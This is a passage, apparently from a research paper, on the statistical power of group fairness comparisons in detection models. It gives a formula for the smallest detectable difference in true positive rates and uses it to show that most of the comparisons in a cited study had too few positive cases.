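$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{m}},$$

where *m* is the number of positive cases in the smallest group, 0.3 is an assumed rate, and 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. By this standard, 12 of their 15 comparisons had too little data for the gap they found. The formula seems too pessimistic for some of them, since seven of the 12 were significant for every disease. One likely reason is that the significance tests combined three simulated cohorts.

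They recommend reporting the number of positive cases and the smallest detectable gap beside every result. With 20 anomalies in each group, the formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 41 percentage points. At an FPR of 1%, the TPRs of E and F differ by 39 points, and an audit with 20 anomalies per group would miss that difference nearly a quarter of the time.
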